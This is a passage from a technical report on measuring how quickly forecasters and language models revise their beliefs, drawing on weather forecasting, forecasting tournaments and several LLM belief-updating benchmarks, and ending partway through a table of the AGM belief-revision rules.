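Griffiths and colleagues explain the Flip-Flop Index in terms of decisions. Suppose you will have a picnic if the chance of rain is under 40% and go to a museum otherwise. Each time the forecast crosses 40%, your plans change. Someone else's threshold might be 20% or 70%. The index adds up the changes of plan after the first one, over every possible threshold, and adjusts for the length of the series. The index is attractive for AI systems because it doesn't require the evaluator to choose a threshold, whereas a latency depends heavily on that choice.

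But neither index depends on the outcome. A chatbot that insists throughout a conversation that Machado never won the Nobel Prize has a Flip-Flop Index of zero, the best possible score, and so does a system that moves straight from the wrong answer to the right one. Measuring jumpiness can supplement a measure of delay, mainly by catching systems that correct themselves and then relapse, but it can't replace one.

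### Jumpiness and accuracy

People tend to trust a forecast more when it hasn't changed since yesterday. Richardson and colleagues tested whether they should, using forecasts of Atlantic storms in 2019–21 from ECMWF, the UK Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. They looked at shifts in the forecast track to the left or right of the storm's actual path, which matter most for where the storm makes landfall.

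Large revisions were normal in the study. The ensemble's mean position shifted sideways by 80 to 90 km on average between a forecast made 120 hours ahead and its update 12 hours later, and by about 50 km between 72 and 60 hours ahead. For comparison, the typical sideways error of ECMWF's 120-hour forecast was around 175 km. Someone deciding whether to evacuate now or wait for the next forecast can use these figures directly.

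The study's abstract reports no link between jumpiness and skill, but the numbers fit the more cautious wording in its conclusions, which report no strong link. For forecasts three to four and a half days ahead, the correlation between the size of the latest change and the forecast's error ranged from about zero to 0.42, depending on the center and the lead time. Ensemble spread predicted error better in 11 of 12 comparisons, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.67.

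Over a whole series of forecasts, total change correlated fairly well with average error (0.54 to 0.67), probably because a series that starts far from the truth has to change more to reach it. With the trend removed, the correlation fell to between −0.30 and −0.01, so series with more flip-flops were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Zsótér and colleagues had also found only a weak relationship between jumps and errors in forecasts for Europe from 2007 to 2009. The two studies share an author, David Richardson, but cover different weather and use different measures.

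The storms with the jumpiest forecasts at one center were mostly not those with the jumpiest forecasts at the others. Neither the British nor the American ensemble flip-flopped over Laura as ECMWF's did. Richardson and colleagues conclude that the jumps come mainly from the individual models, or from ensembles with too few members, and less from the weather. But in northern Australia, Griffiths and colleagues found that wind forecasts flip-flopped more in summer than in winter, which they attributed to the less stable summer climate.

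In *Is considering (in)consistency between runs so useless for weather forecasting?*, Marchal, Bouttier and Nuissier (2025) studied a year of heavy-rain forecasts from Météo-France's regional ensemble, which has 17 members and runs four times a day. They counted a risk when at least one member exceeded a given amount of rain, such as 30 mm in a day. They then compared risks that appeared only in the latest run with risks that appeared in all four runs that day.

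The latest run's probabilities were about right on average, but for most rainfall amounts they were too high for new risks and too low for risks that had persisted from earlier runs. When Marchal and colleagues fitted a statistical correction for 30 mm of rain, a forecast of 20% became about 30% if the risk had persisted and nearly zero if it was new. Using the earlier runs made the probabilities more reliable but did not help separate wet days from dry ones.

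Marchal and colleagues suggest that this result comes from the ensemble's small size, which would not be a reason to reward consistency. The ensemble has only 17 members. If the true chance of heavy rain is 5% and the members are independent, about 42% of runs will contain no member with heavy rain (0.95 to the power of 17). A risk that appears in four runs out of four is therefore probably larger than the last run alone indicates, because four samples are better than one. If so, the earlier runs add information that the latest run should already have contained, and the revisions themselves provide no information about the weather.

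A table in ECMWF's guidance shows the same effect more strongly for single yes-or-no forecasts of rain at Volkel, in the Netherlands. It rained 36% of the time when only the latest of three forecasts predicted rain, and 74% of the time when all three did. A yes-or-no forecast leaves out the probability of rain, and the older forecasts recover some of that information. A chatbot's earlier answers could easily add information in the same way if it gives only its current answer, without a probability.

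### Why forecasters smooth their revisions

A human forecaster who receives a new model run has to decide how much of the change to pass on. Richardson and colleagues describe this dilemma at the US National Hurricane Center. If forecasters adopt the full change and the next run swings back, the published track moves back and forth like a windshield wiper. A smaller revision makes this less likely.

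According to guidance from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), forecasters who want to minimize error over a long period should always follow the latest forecast. They may still hold back a revision for reasons the guidance calls "psychology not statistics": customers lose confidence in forecasts that jump around, and they may take precautions that are expensive or hard to undo.

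Revising a forecast gradually delays information that users need. Suppose new evidence raises the chance of a flood from 20% to 80%, and a cautious forecaster publishes 50% today and 80% tomorrow. If 80% is right, publishing 50% worsens today's expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.25. A farmer who moves livestock once the forecast risk reaches 60% also loses a day. In this report's terms, the forecaster has deliberately under-updated and added a day of excess latency. The next model run may also raise the probability again, leaving the published forecast even further behind.

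Yet revising only partway toward the newest forecast isn't always a mistake, and ECMWF's own page is not quite consistent about it. In a training exercise described there, students had to turn a series of single model runs into one forecast, and the page rates "accept most recent forecast" as moderate to poor, below a weighted average that favors the newer runs. Single runs contain errors that the next run may not share, so part of a jump between runs often reverses, and averaging removes some of that noise. About 15% of forecasts issued 12 or 24 hours earlier beat the latest one at two days ahead, and about 40% do at six days. Damping a jump is therefore right only if jumps of that kind tend to reverse.

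Official forecasts aren't always smoother than automated ones. In the winter of 2020, Griffiths and colleagues compared the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's official wind forecasts for southern Australia with an automated blend of several models. Over the three days before the forecast date, the official forecasts had a Flip-Flop Index above 30 degrees in 2.5% of cases, against 0.5% for the blend. The blend was also slightly more accurate. The meteorologists on duty chose which models to follow and adjusted the result by hand, which seems to have added noise. Pressure to look consistent gives forecasters a motive to smooth their forecasts, but researchers still have to measure whether they do.

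### Revisions should be unpredictable

There is a general rule for telling justified revisions from unjustified ones. Let pₜ be the probability of an event given everything known at time t. Then

expected value of pₜ₊₁, given everything known at time t = pₜ

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. A forecaster may expect to change the forecast tomorrow, but shouldn't be able to predict whether it will rise or fall on average.

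Today's probability of an event is the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, each weighted by how likely it is. For example, before two tosses of a fair coin, the chance of two heads is 25%. After the first toss it will be either 50% or zero, with equal chances, and the average of those is 25%. A forecaster who gives 60% today but expects to give 70% tomorrow on average should therefore already be giving 70%.

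In 1987, the economist William Nordhaus turned this rule into a test of revised economic forecasts. The test checks whether someone could have predicted the revisions from the earlier forecasts. If upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, the forecaster is smoothing. This happened in the flood example, where anyone who knew the forecaster's habits could see the published 50% and expect a rise. If downward revisions tend to follow upward ones, the forecaster is overreacting and then partly reversing the change.

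The rule allows large revisions and reversals, as long as nobody could have predicted them. According to ECMWF's guidance, the last of three successive forecasts continues the trend of the first two about half the time and reverses it about half the time, which is roughly what one would expect if revisions were unpredictable. Forecasters who extrapolate a trend in the model runs therefore do badly.

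Correlation between revisions detects smoothing well but ordinary under-updating poorly. The half-speed system in the previous section gives each new item of evidence too little weight and never makes up the shortfall later. Its last revision is little help in predicting the next, which depends on new evidence. Its credence does predictably stay too close to 50% for the evidence it has seen, and on average it will move further from 50%.

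### The movement test

A test that looks for this kind of drift comes from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. It compares how much a person's beliefs move with how much more certain the person becomes. For a series of probabilities,

movement = sum of (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² over all the steps

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

uncertainty reduction = uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end

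Uncertainty is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at 0 and 1. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction, whatever the evidence is and however it arrives. The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step from p to p′,

movement − uncertainty reduction = (p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

By the martingale property, the average of p′ is p, so the last expression averages zero. The same is true at every step, so the sum also averages zero.

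In the coin example, uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16 and ends at zero. If the first toss is tails, the belief goes from 25% to zero and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the belief goes to 50% and then to zero or 100%, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, as the theorem requires.

Now take a forecaster whose probabilities for some event are 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and finally 1, when the event happens. The movement is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.51, and the uncertainty reduction is 0.25. The forecaster moved twice as much as expected, which looks like overreaction. (The Flip-Flop Index of the series is 0.23.)

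This one series does not prove that the forecaster is irrational, because the theorem is about averages, and even a perfectly rational forecaster will sometimes receive news that points one way and then the other. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, starting from 0.5, a rational person's movement exceeds 2.065 at most 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is about 1.31. The movement in this series, 0.51, is well below both figures.

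Too little movement is even harder to establish, and a single series of forecasts can never establish it. For example, suppose a politician has a 50% chance of winning an election and will win unless he makes a gaffe in the next 100 days. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly. If he never makes one, an observer's belief rises from 50% to 100% in 100 small steps, with a total movement of only about 0.003. The observer appears to have revised far too slowly, but every revision was correct. In the other half of cases, a gaffe drops the belief to zero in one large step, so total movement averages 0.25 across all cases.

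So the movement test needs many series. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, or about a dozen series that start at 0.5 and run until the answer is known. That is enough for the statistics to be valid, but too few to detect a moderate fault reliably. In their simulations, some reasoners gave each signal 85% of its proper weight. The movement test detected this fault 13% of the time with 10 series and 63% of the time with 100. A simple test for correlation between successive revisions detected it only 14% of the time with 100 series.

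Augenblick and Rabin then applied the test to real forecasts. They divided movement by uncertainty reduction, so that 1 is the rational value.

| Source of the probabilities | Number of events | Movement ÷ uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting world events | 291 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, a website's algorithm for baseball games | 11,753 | 0.931 |
| Betfair, a betting market, on sports matches | 286,257 | 1.046 |

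The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. Random error in the forecasts they entered could explain this only if the errors were implausibly large. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to move too much in the second. Betfair's figure fell to 1.012 once Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades. The baseball algorithm's forecasts moved slightly too little. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the algorithm may have relied on past games that no longer resembled current ones.

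The test has a serious gap as a measure of latency. It detects evidence that a forecaster has weighed badly, but it can miss evidence that had no effect on the forecaster's beliefs. A forecaster who never sees a piece of evidence, or ignores it, can still pass, because those beliefs are right for someone with less information. Someone who reads the news once a month passes as easily as someone who reads it hourly.

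### How good human forecasters revise

Delay did affect scores in the tournament that supplied those volunteers. From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a research team, collected forecasts of world events in a competition funded by a US intelligence research agency. Participants could change their probabilities at any time. The organizers carried each forecast forward until the participant changed it, calculated a Brier score for every day, and averaged the daily scores.

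Under this rule, each day of delay worsens the forecaster's score. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, and on day 50 some news justifies a move from 30% to 90%. The event then happens. A forecaster who takes 10 days to react has a Brier score of 0.49 instead of 0.01 on each of those days, which adds 0.048 to the 100-day average. (The tournament's own scale doubles these numbers.) The score penalizes both slow revision and a bad first guess but can't separate them. An AI evaluation could adopt it without choosing a threshold.

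Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, used over 400,000 of these forecasts, on almost 500 questions, to find out how the best participants revised. They measured how often people updated, how large the updates were, and how often people deliberately re-entered the same number. For example, someone might give President Assad of Syria a 25% chance of losing power, confirm the 25%, then move to 45% and later to 9%. That counts as one confirmation and two changes, with an average change of (20 + 36) ÷ 2 = 28 percentage points.

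The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while weaker ones tended to confirm their first judgment or to make rare, large revisions. This fits the finding that the volunteers' forecasts, as a group, moved too much. It also fits the fact that people who seldom check the news have more to catch up on each time.

Forecasters who made small updates did better because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so their results don't show that small steps make a forecaster accurate. Those who updated often took in more information and improved as the questions went on, which is closer to what a latency measure is meant to capture. In an experiment they describe in Scientific American, the researchers gave about half the participants, chosen at random, an hour of training in prediction. The trained group then updated more often, in smaller steps, and was more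 accurate than the control group. The training may have improved accuracy in other ways as well, but in their statistical analysis, Atanasov and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the smaller steps.

Small steps may be the wrong habit for a system that starts out confidently wrong. If a reliable report settles the matter, the system should make one large revision. The tournament's questions, by contrast, mostly stayed uncertain for months, and news about them came gradually.

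### What carries over to AI systems

Weather forecasters have advantages that an AI evaluator often lacks. Their evidence arrives on a fixed schedule and in similar amounts, so they can calculate the normal size of a revision, such as 80 to 90 km for a hurricane forecast five days ahead. They also learn the outcome within days and accumulate thousands of cases. In a conversation with a chatbot, one message may contain decisive evidence and the next none, so revisions have no normal size. A Flip-Flop Index can therefore compare two chatbots only if both receive the same messages in the same order.

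A hurricane happens only once, but an evaluator can return a language model to the same starting point as often as needed, and so can test the martingale property directly. The evaluator records the model's credence, shows it each possible next item of evidence in a separate copy of the conversation, and averages the resulting credences, weighting each by the probability the model gave to that item. If the martingale property holds, the average should match the original credence. Researchers have begun to run martingale tests on language models. EvolveCast, the benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, compares models' revisions with those of human forecasters.

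Accounting for random variation in the forecaster's answers matters more for AI than for weather. This variation adds movement unrelated to the evidence, and in Augenblick and Rabin's analysis it adds twice its variance at each step. If a model's stated probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten steps add 0.2 to the movement, nearly as much as the 0.25 that a rational forecaster starting at 0.5 would show in total. Averaging several answers at each step reduces this added movement.

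The other concerns the choice of cases. A latency test uses beliefs that the evaluator knows to be wrong, and on these even a perfect reasoner's revisions are predictable, because they tend toward the truth. In the previous section's example, Bayes' rule took the credence in a false claim from 0.9 to 0.004 in seven steps. The movement is 0.17 and the uncertainty reduction is 0.09, so an ideal reasoner appears to move about twice as much as it should. The movement test is valid only on questions chosen without regard to whether the system was right. An evaluator who wants both measures therefore has to run the movement test on the full set of questions and calculate latency on those the system initially got wrong.

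## Testing updates on evidence that arrives piece by piece

Psychologists measured slow belief revision in people decades before anyone could test a language model. A typical experiment used two bookbags, one holding 700 red and 300 blue poker chips and the other 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter chose a bag at random, drew chips one at a time, putting each one back, and asked people how likely the bag was to be the mostly red one.

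Each red chip favors the mostly red bag by 7 to 3, and each blue chip favors the other bag equally. After eight red chips and four blue, the blues cancel four of the reds, and the remaining four reds give odds of (7 ÷ 3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the right answer is 97%. Most people say about 70%, which would be right after a single red chip, so they move only a quarter as far as they should in log-odds.

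Psychologists call under-updating conservatism. Phillips and Edwards (1966) studied it in three experiments in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*. People came closer to Bayes' rule when each piece of evidence was weaker, but neither the starting probability nor the amount of evidence affected how conservative they were. The same person could therefore look nearly ideal in a test with many weak clues and slow in a test with a few strong ones, so a latency test for AI systems should vary the strength of the evidence.

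### Coins and films

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, adapted the bookbag task for seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest of their four environments, a model sees 100 flips of a coin, one per turn, and has to predict the next flip. The coin lands heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. For a reasoner who starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives an exact answer:

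probability of heads on the next flip = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After three heads in four flips, that is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%.

The researchers probe the model with a multiple-choice question and read the probability it gives to each option letter. Models often favor a particular letter whatever it stands for, so the researchers repeat the question, rotating the options until each has appeared in every position, and combine the results.

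The models usually moved in the right direction. Smaller ones stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too close to 0 or 100% when the exact answer was much less extreme. The wording of the question may explain some of this overshoot. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 75% of the time should still answer "heads" every time when asked to predict the next flip. A chat model trained to give the best answer might do the same, putting nearly all its probability on "heads" without overestimating the coin's bias. Asking the model to choose among several possible biases would help distinguish this effect from a real overestimate.

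A second environment also provides exact probabilities for comparison. The model receives descriptions of four types of film viewer and 50 ratings by a new viewer, then has to identify the viewer's type and predict how they would rate one more film. Samanta and colleagues measured how far the model's probabilities were from the exact ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

| Model | Distance from Bayes: type of viewer | Distance from Bayes: next rating |
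|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at working out the type of viewer but worse at predicting the rating. The reference has an unfair advantage because it uses the full spread of ratings for each type, while the models are given only averages. This handicap is the same for every model, so it doesn't explain why the larger ones did worse. In a latency test, the choice of probe can therefore reverse a ranking, because a model may revise its belief about the viewer well and still give poor forecasts that depend on that belief.

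The other two environments, Reddit disputes and medical triage, have no exact answer, but they show that the conversation itself affects models' judgments. In the disputes, models read a post in pieces and judged whether the poster was in the wrong. They gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they were advising a simulated poster who told them the story than when they only read the same facts. This gap was widest early on. The largest models mostly closed it as evidence against the poster accumulated, while smaller ones tended to keep favoring the poster.

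### Consistent updates can still be too small

An evaluator can also test whether a model's updates match the likelihoods it assigns to the evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, using short texts on topics such as a reader's favorite author. They divided the probability a model assigned to the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" if the favorite was Jane Austen by the probability it assigned if the favorite was William Shakespeare. Under Bayes' theorem, this likelihood ratio is the factor by which the sentence should change the model's odds for Austen against Shakespeare. In separate runs, they measured how much the sentence actually changed those odds.

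Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between expected and observed updates ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. This measure of consistency rose with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906. All the models had been trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

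A high correlation doesn't mean the updates are large enough. The half-speed system described earlier, which always moves half as far as it should in log-odds, would have a correlation of 1. The slope of observed against expected updates is more informative, and for that system it would be 0.5. The published slopes run from 0.30 to 0.48, so every model under-updated by this measure.

The method may cause part of the shortfall. Random error in the expected updates flattens the slope, and those updates are calculated from the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend on wording as well as meaning. Imran and colleagues found flatter slopes when the evidence sentences were less probable, and suggest that this is related to the under-updating.

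In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) applied the same measure round by round. In one of their games, a model plays repeatedly against an opponent of one of two types. Each type chooses action A or B with known probabilities, so every action has an exact likelihood ratio. The researchers asked the model which type it faced and trained a simple statistical readout to predict the type from the model's internal activity.

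According to the internal readout, Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size at first but too small later. They also became less consistent, with consistency falling to less than half its initial value by round 10. Under Bayes' rule, the same action should change the log-odds by the same amount in round 10 as in round 1. The shrinking updates may be an artifact of the readout. An ideal reasoner's log-odds keep growing as evidence accumulates, but a readout that is right only about three-quarters of the time can't justify extreme probabilities, so its changes would shrink even if the model's belief changed by the right amount. If the effect is real, contrary evidence will produce a longer latency late in a conversation than the same evidence would near the start.

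The position of the evidence in the text may matter too. Sobotka and colleagues found the opponent's first and latest actions easiest to recover from Llama's internal activity, and those in the middle hardest. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) suggests why position might matter. The researchers blocked some of the routes by which information travels through a model trained to imitate Bayes' rule. Its accuracy fell by 16% when it had to combine all the evidence at once, and by 28% when it had to carry a running belief from item to item. That model, at least, seems to reread the evidence for each answer instead of adjusting a stored belief.

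Under-updating isn't universal even among similar models. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), Qwen3-32B forecast each number in a series twice, first from two steps ahead and then from one. The revision between the two forecasts predicted the remaining error, showing that the model overreacted. It overreacted most when shocks to the series soon faded and least when they were permanent. People show the same pattern in this task, although they under-update in experiments with poker chips. Whether a system under-updates or overreacts therefore depends partly on the kind of evidence, and a latency measured with coins may not apply to news.

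### A human crowd as the reference

News has no exact likelihood ratio, so EvolveCast, the benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, compares models' updates with those of human forecasters. It contains 1,613 pairings of a news item with one of 203 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each new comment by a forecaster, the researchers picked the article from the preceding week that best matched it. A model first gives a probability as of the question's opening date, then another as of the article's date, with a short excerpt from it in the prompt.

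Yuan and colleagues tested six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three of them trained for step-by-step reasoning. The models' probabilities moved in the same direction as the crowd's (up, down or not at all) in 21% to 35% of cases. Picking one of the three at random would give 33%. When they asked only whether the news should raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, the best model agreed with the crowd in 49% of cases, compared with 34% when the same model gave probabilities.

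The scoring probably accounts for some of that difference. Models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so their smallest change was about 10 percentage points, but the scoring counted any change in the crowd's figure. A model that answered 6 both times while the crowd moved from 60% to 62% was therefore marked wrong. The researchers also tried inferring confidence from the probabilities of the words in the model's answer. As they describe it, this measures confidence in whichever answer the model gave, so a switch from a confident yes to an equally confident no could register as no change.

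The crowd is also an imperfect standard. Its change is measured from the question's opening to the date of the article, so it reflects everything forecasters learned in between, while the model sees one short excerpt. The researchers partly addressed this by giving models all the intermediate news items, but agreement fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Crowds can also revise badly. The Good Judgment volunteers discussed earlier moved their forecasts 20% too much, and if Metaculus forecasters do the same, a model that moves less could be closer to the right answer.

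A more serious problem affects the comparison of magnitudes. Before comparing, Yuan and colleagues transform the crowd's probability P into a score h:

h = σ(1 + log₂ P), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This formula is applied to the crowd's probabilities but not to the model's. It leaves 50% unchanged but turns 100% into 73%, so it distorts the size of the crowd's revisions.

| Crowd's revision | Actual change (percentage points) | Change after the formula |
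|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | +40 | +20 |
| 50% to 10% | −40 | −41 |
| 55% to 70% | +15 | +8.5 |

The last row is the product-launch example from the start of this report. Under this formula, a model that matched the crowd by moving 15 points would be 6.5 points off. A model that moved only 5 points would score better, at 3.5 points off, even though it under-updated.

P is defined as the crowd's probability for the *correct* outcome, while the model's probability is for "yes". If the researchers' code follows this definition literally, a model that agrees with the crowd on a question that resolved "no" will count as moving the opposite way, which would also lower the directional scores.

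The published magnitude scores are squared or symmetric errors, so they can't show whether a model updated too little or too much. This makes the evidence that these models under-update weaker than it first appears. That evidence comes largely from the two bigger reasoning models, which, when asked only which way to update, tended to answer that the news should change nothing.

### A logical checker as the reference

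*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses a program to generate conversations about invented objects, so that models can't rely on remembered facts. A conversation might start with the rule that tools are generally made of titanium and the fact that a Zibber is a tool, then ask whether the Zibber is made of titanium. Each later turn adds a fact that may support the current answer, defeat it or have no bearing on it. After every turn, a second program applies formal rules to work out whether the right answer is yes, no or unknown, so the test doesn't need a crowd to judge the answers.

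The most relevant turns are those where the model has just answered "yes" and the new fact defeats that answer. In conversations about general rules and their exceptions, GPT-5.1 revised its answer correctly on 3.5% of these turns. GPT-5-mini did so on 20.3%, although it correctly identified the new fact as weakening the claim on 95.4%. Llama 3.1 70B revised its answer correctly on 14.9% and identified the weakening on 85.1%. These models could apparently recognize disconfirming evidence and still keep the answer it defeated.

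But the recognition rates depend on the order of the questions. The models gave their answer before describing the effect of the new fact. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for five open models, recognition fell sharply in four of them, including from 97% to 26% for Gemma-4-31B. GPT-5-mini wasn't retested, so its 95.4% might also fall if the order were reversed.

Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on supporting facts than on defeating ones when it answered directly, but only 1 point more accurate when it reasoned first. GPT-5-mini had the same 67-point gap even though it also reasons before answering. It had almost no gap on a simpler task, in which objects inherit properties from their categories.

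Sadhu and colleagues also report how often a model kept its first answer throughout a stretch of conversation in which the right answer changed. GPT-5.1 did this in 43% of cases and GPT-5-mini in only 2%. So GPT-5-mini seems to have revised its answer late more often than it failed to revise at all. Alternatively, it may sometimes have switched to "unknown" when the checker required "no". That would be a defensible reply to some items, because an exception to a rule shows that the rule doesn't apply, but not that the opposite is true.

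The irrelevant facts in these conversations show how often a model makes false corrections. In one version of the inheritance task, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer on 36% of turns with irrelevant facts, compared with under 1% for GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B. Changing its answers so readily did not make the Llama model better at revising wrong ones. Its gap between supporting and defeating facts on inheritance tasks was 48 points, compared with 25 for each of the other two models.

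### Testing without knowing the answer

Some questions have no agreed answer, and others won't have one for years. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, therefore test only whether a model's changes of belief are predictable, which the martingale property rules out. They take a model's belief at one point in its reasoning, measure how it changes by a later point, and fit a line across many questions:

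change in belief = score × starting belief + constant + random error

A score of zero means the starting belief doesn't predict the change. With a score of 0.1, a model that starts at 80% will on average move 6 points further up (or less far down) than one that starts at 20%. The researchers call this entrenchment, because beliefs move further toward the side they were already on.

The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from Reddit and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and estimated that model's belief at each stage. When models reasoned step by step on their own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.04 on forecasting and 0.10 on contested opinions.

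Random error in measuring the starting belief can't explain these positive scores. If GPT-4o overestimates the starting belief, the next change will look too low, which lowers the score. Writing style is a more plausible artifact, because reasoning often opens tentatively and ends firmly, and GPT-4o might rate the firmer wording as a stronger belief.

He and colleagues found that setups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. This fits entrenchment better than another possible explanation for a positive score, that the model gives too little weight to its information at first and catches up as it reasons. If the model were catching up, moving further from 50% would improve its forecasts.

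These tests involve a model's own reasoning, with no new outside evidence, so they don't measure correction latency directly. They do suggest that if a model reasons at length about a question before receiving contrary evidence, it may hold a wrong belief more firmly and need more evidence to drop it.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can change its stated belief even when it sees no new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers left in the context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. An evaluator who keeps repeated test questions in the conversation history could mistake this drift for a response to evidence. A control conversation with the same questions but no evidence would reveal it.

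### Newer models

Most of the models above are small or at least a year old. Two studies from October 2026 tested newer models and reached very different conclusions, apparently because they gave them different tasks.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built an artificial science game in which a model identifies an invented protein from experimental results. The game supplies the starting probabilities and the chance of each result for each type of protein. The researchers used these to calculate what Bayes' rule implies for the results the model saw. Models that answered without reasoning violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula.

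In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) left the model to judge how strong the evidence was. They asked, for example, whether a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. They showed the model up to 16 published results on related drugs, genes and cells, and measured its belief before the first result and after each one. They tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and versions of the open model Qwen3-30B.

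Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol could usually rank true hypotheses above false ones, but their Brier scores were no better than answering 50% every time. Their probabilities were too low on average, and their updates were too large. Igoe and colleagues measured the updates by comparing each change in a model's odds with how much more often the hypothesis turned out to be true after changes of that size. If a model multiplies its odds by ten, the hypothesis should be true at ten times the odds it would have had without the update, but the actual difference was smaller. Training a version of Qwen3-30B further, with a reward based on the Brier score, brought its updates closest to the right size.

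Together, the two results suggest that current reasoning models can do the arithmetic of belief revision but still give real evidence too much or too little weight. If a latency test states every likelihood ratio in the prompt, a strong model may show no excess latency, and evaluators will learn little about how it would handle a newspaper article.

### From the size of an update to a latency

Few of these researchers set out to measure a delay in belief revision. Measuring one requires a wrong starting belief, several probes and a rule for deciding when the belief has changed, and most of the studies lack at least one of these.

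| Study | What the published results give | Could the same design give a latency? |
|---|---|---|
| Samanta and colleagues | Distance from Bayes' rule after each item | Yes, for the type of film viewer |
| Imran and colleagues | Size and consistency of single updates | No, there is only one update per case |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Size and consistency of updates in each round | Yes, for cases that start with the wrong type |
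| Yuan and colleagues | Direction and size of one revision | Only with a probe after each news item |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Share of revisions made at once, and share never made | Yes, in turns |
| He and colleagues | Predictable drift during reasoning | No, there is no new outside evidence |
| Filbry and colleagues | Distance from Bayes' rule after each experiment | Yes, with an exact reference |
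| Igoe and colleagues | Whether updates are the right size | Yes, but without an exact reference |

A model that is still wrong after 16 results in the biology test may have judged them correctly, because the test's designers deliberately gave some hypotheses little useful evidence. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* has another suitable design, which tracks the probability a model gives to the true answer after each turn of Twenty Questions. The Qwen3 models in that study struggled to update even when the researchers controlled for the quality of the questions.

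The size of an update gives a rough estimate of latency. A system that always moves a fraction s of the proper distance in log-odds needs about 1 ÷ s times as much evidence to reach the same threshold as one that moves the full distance. The people who answered 70% in the bookbag example would need four times as many chips. The highest slope that Imran and colleagues report, 0.48, implies about twice as much evidence, and the lowest, 0.30, implies over three times as much. This estimate assumes that the fraction stays the same from item to item. If it shrinks over a long interaction, as it seemed to for Llama 3.1 70B, the true latency will be longer.

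Sadhu and colleagues come closest to measuring a real latency with their rule-based conversations, because they record the model's answer after every turn and the checker identifies the turn at which the right answer changed. Counting the turns from that change to the model's revision would give the share of late corrections. Subtracting the published percentages for immediate and missing revisions doesn't give this share, because they count different things. Cases in which the model never revised could be treated as censored in a Kaplan-Meier curve.

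## Testing corrections and retractions within a conversation

When a user tells a chatbot that a meeting has moved from Thursday to Monday, the chatbot doesn't need to weigh evidence. If the model has to accept such statements as true, what it should believe after each turn follows logically from what the user has said, and a program can serve as the reference updater. The program changes its answer in the same turn as the correction, so any additional turns the model takes to change its own answer are excess latency.

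### The AGM rules

The standard rules for belief revision date from 1985 and are called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic rules.

| Rule | What it requires | How the chatbot could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Accept the new information | It hears that the meeting is on Monday and still answers Thursday |
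| Consistency | Hold no contradictory beliefs, unless the new information contradicts itself | It puts the same meeting on both days |
| Inclusion | Add only the new information and what follows from it and the old beliefs | It hears that the meeting is in Room 4 and concludes that there will be lunch |
| Vacuity | If the new information fits the old beliefs, keep them all | It hears about Room 4 and no longer knows who is chairing |
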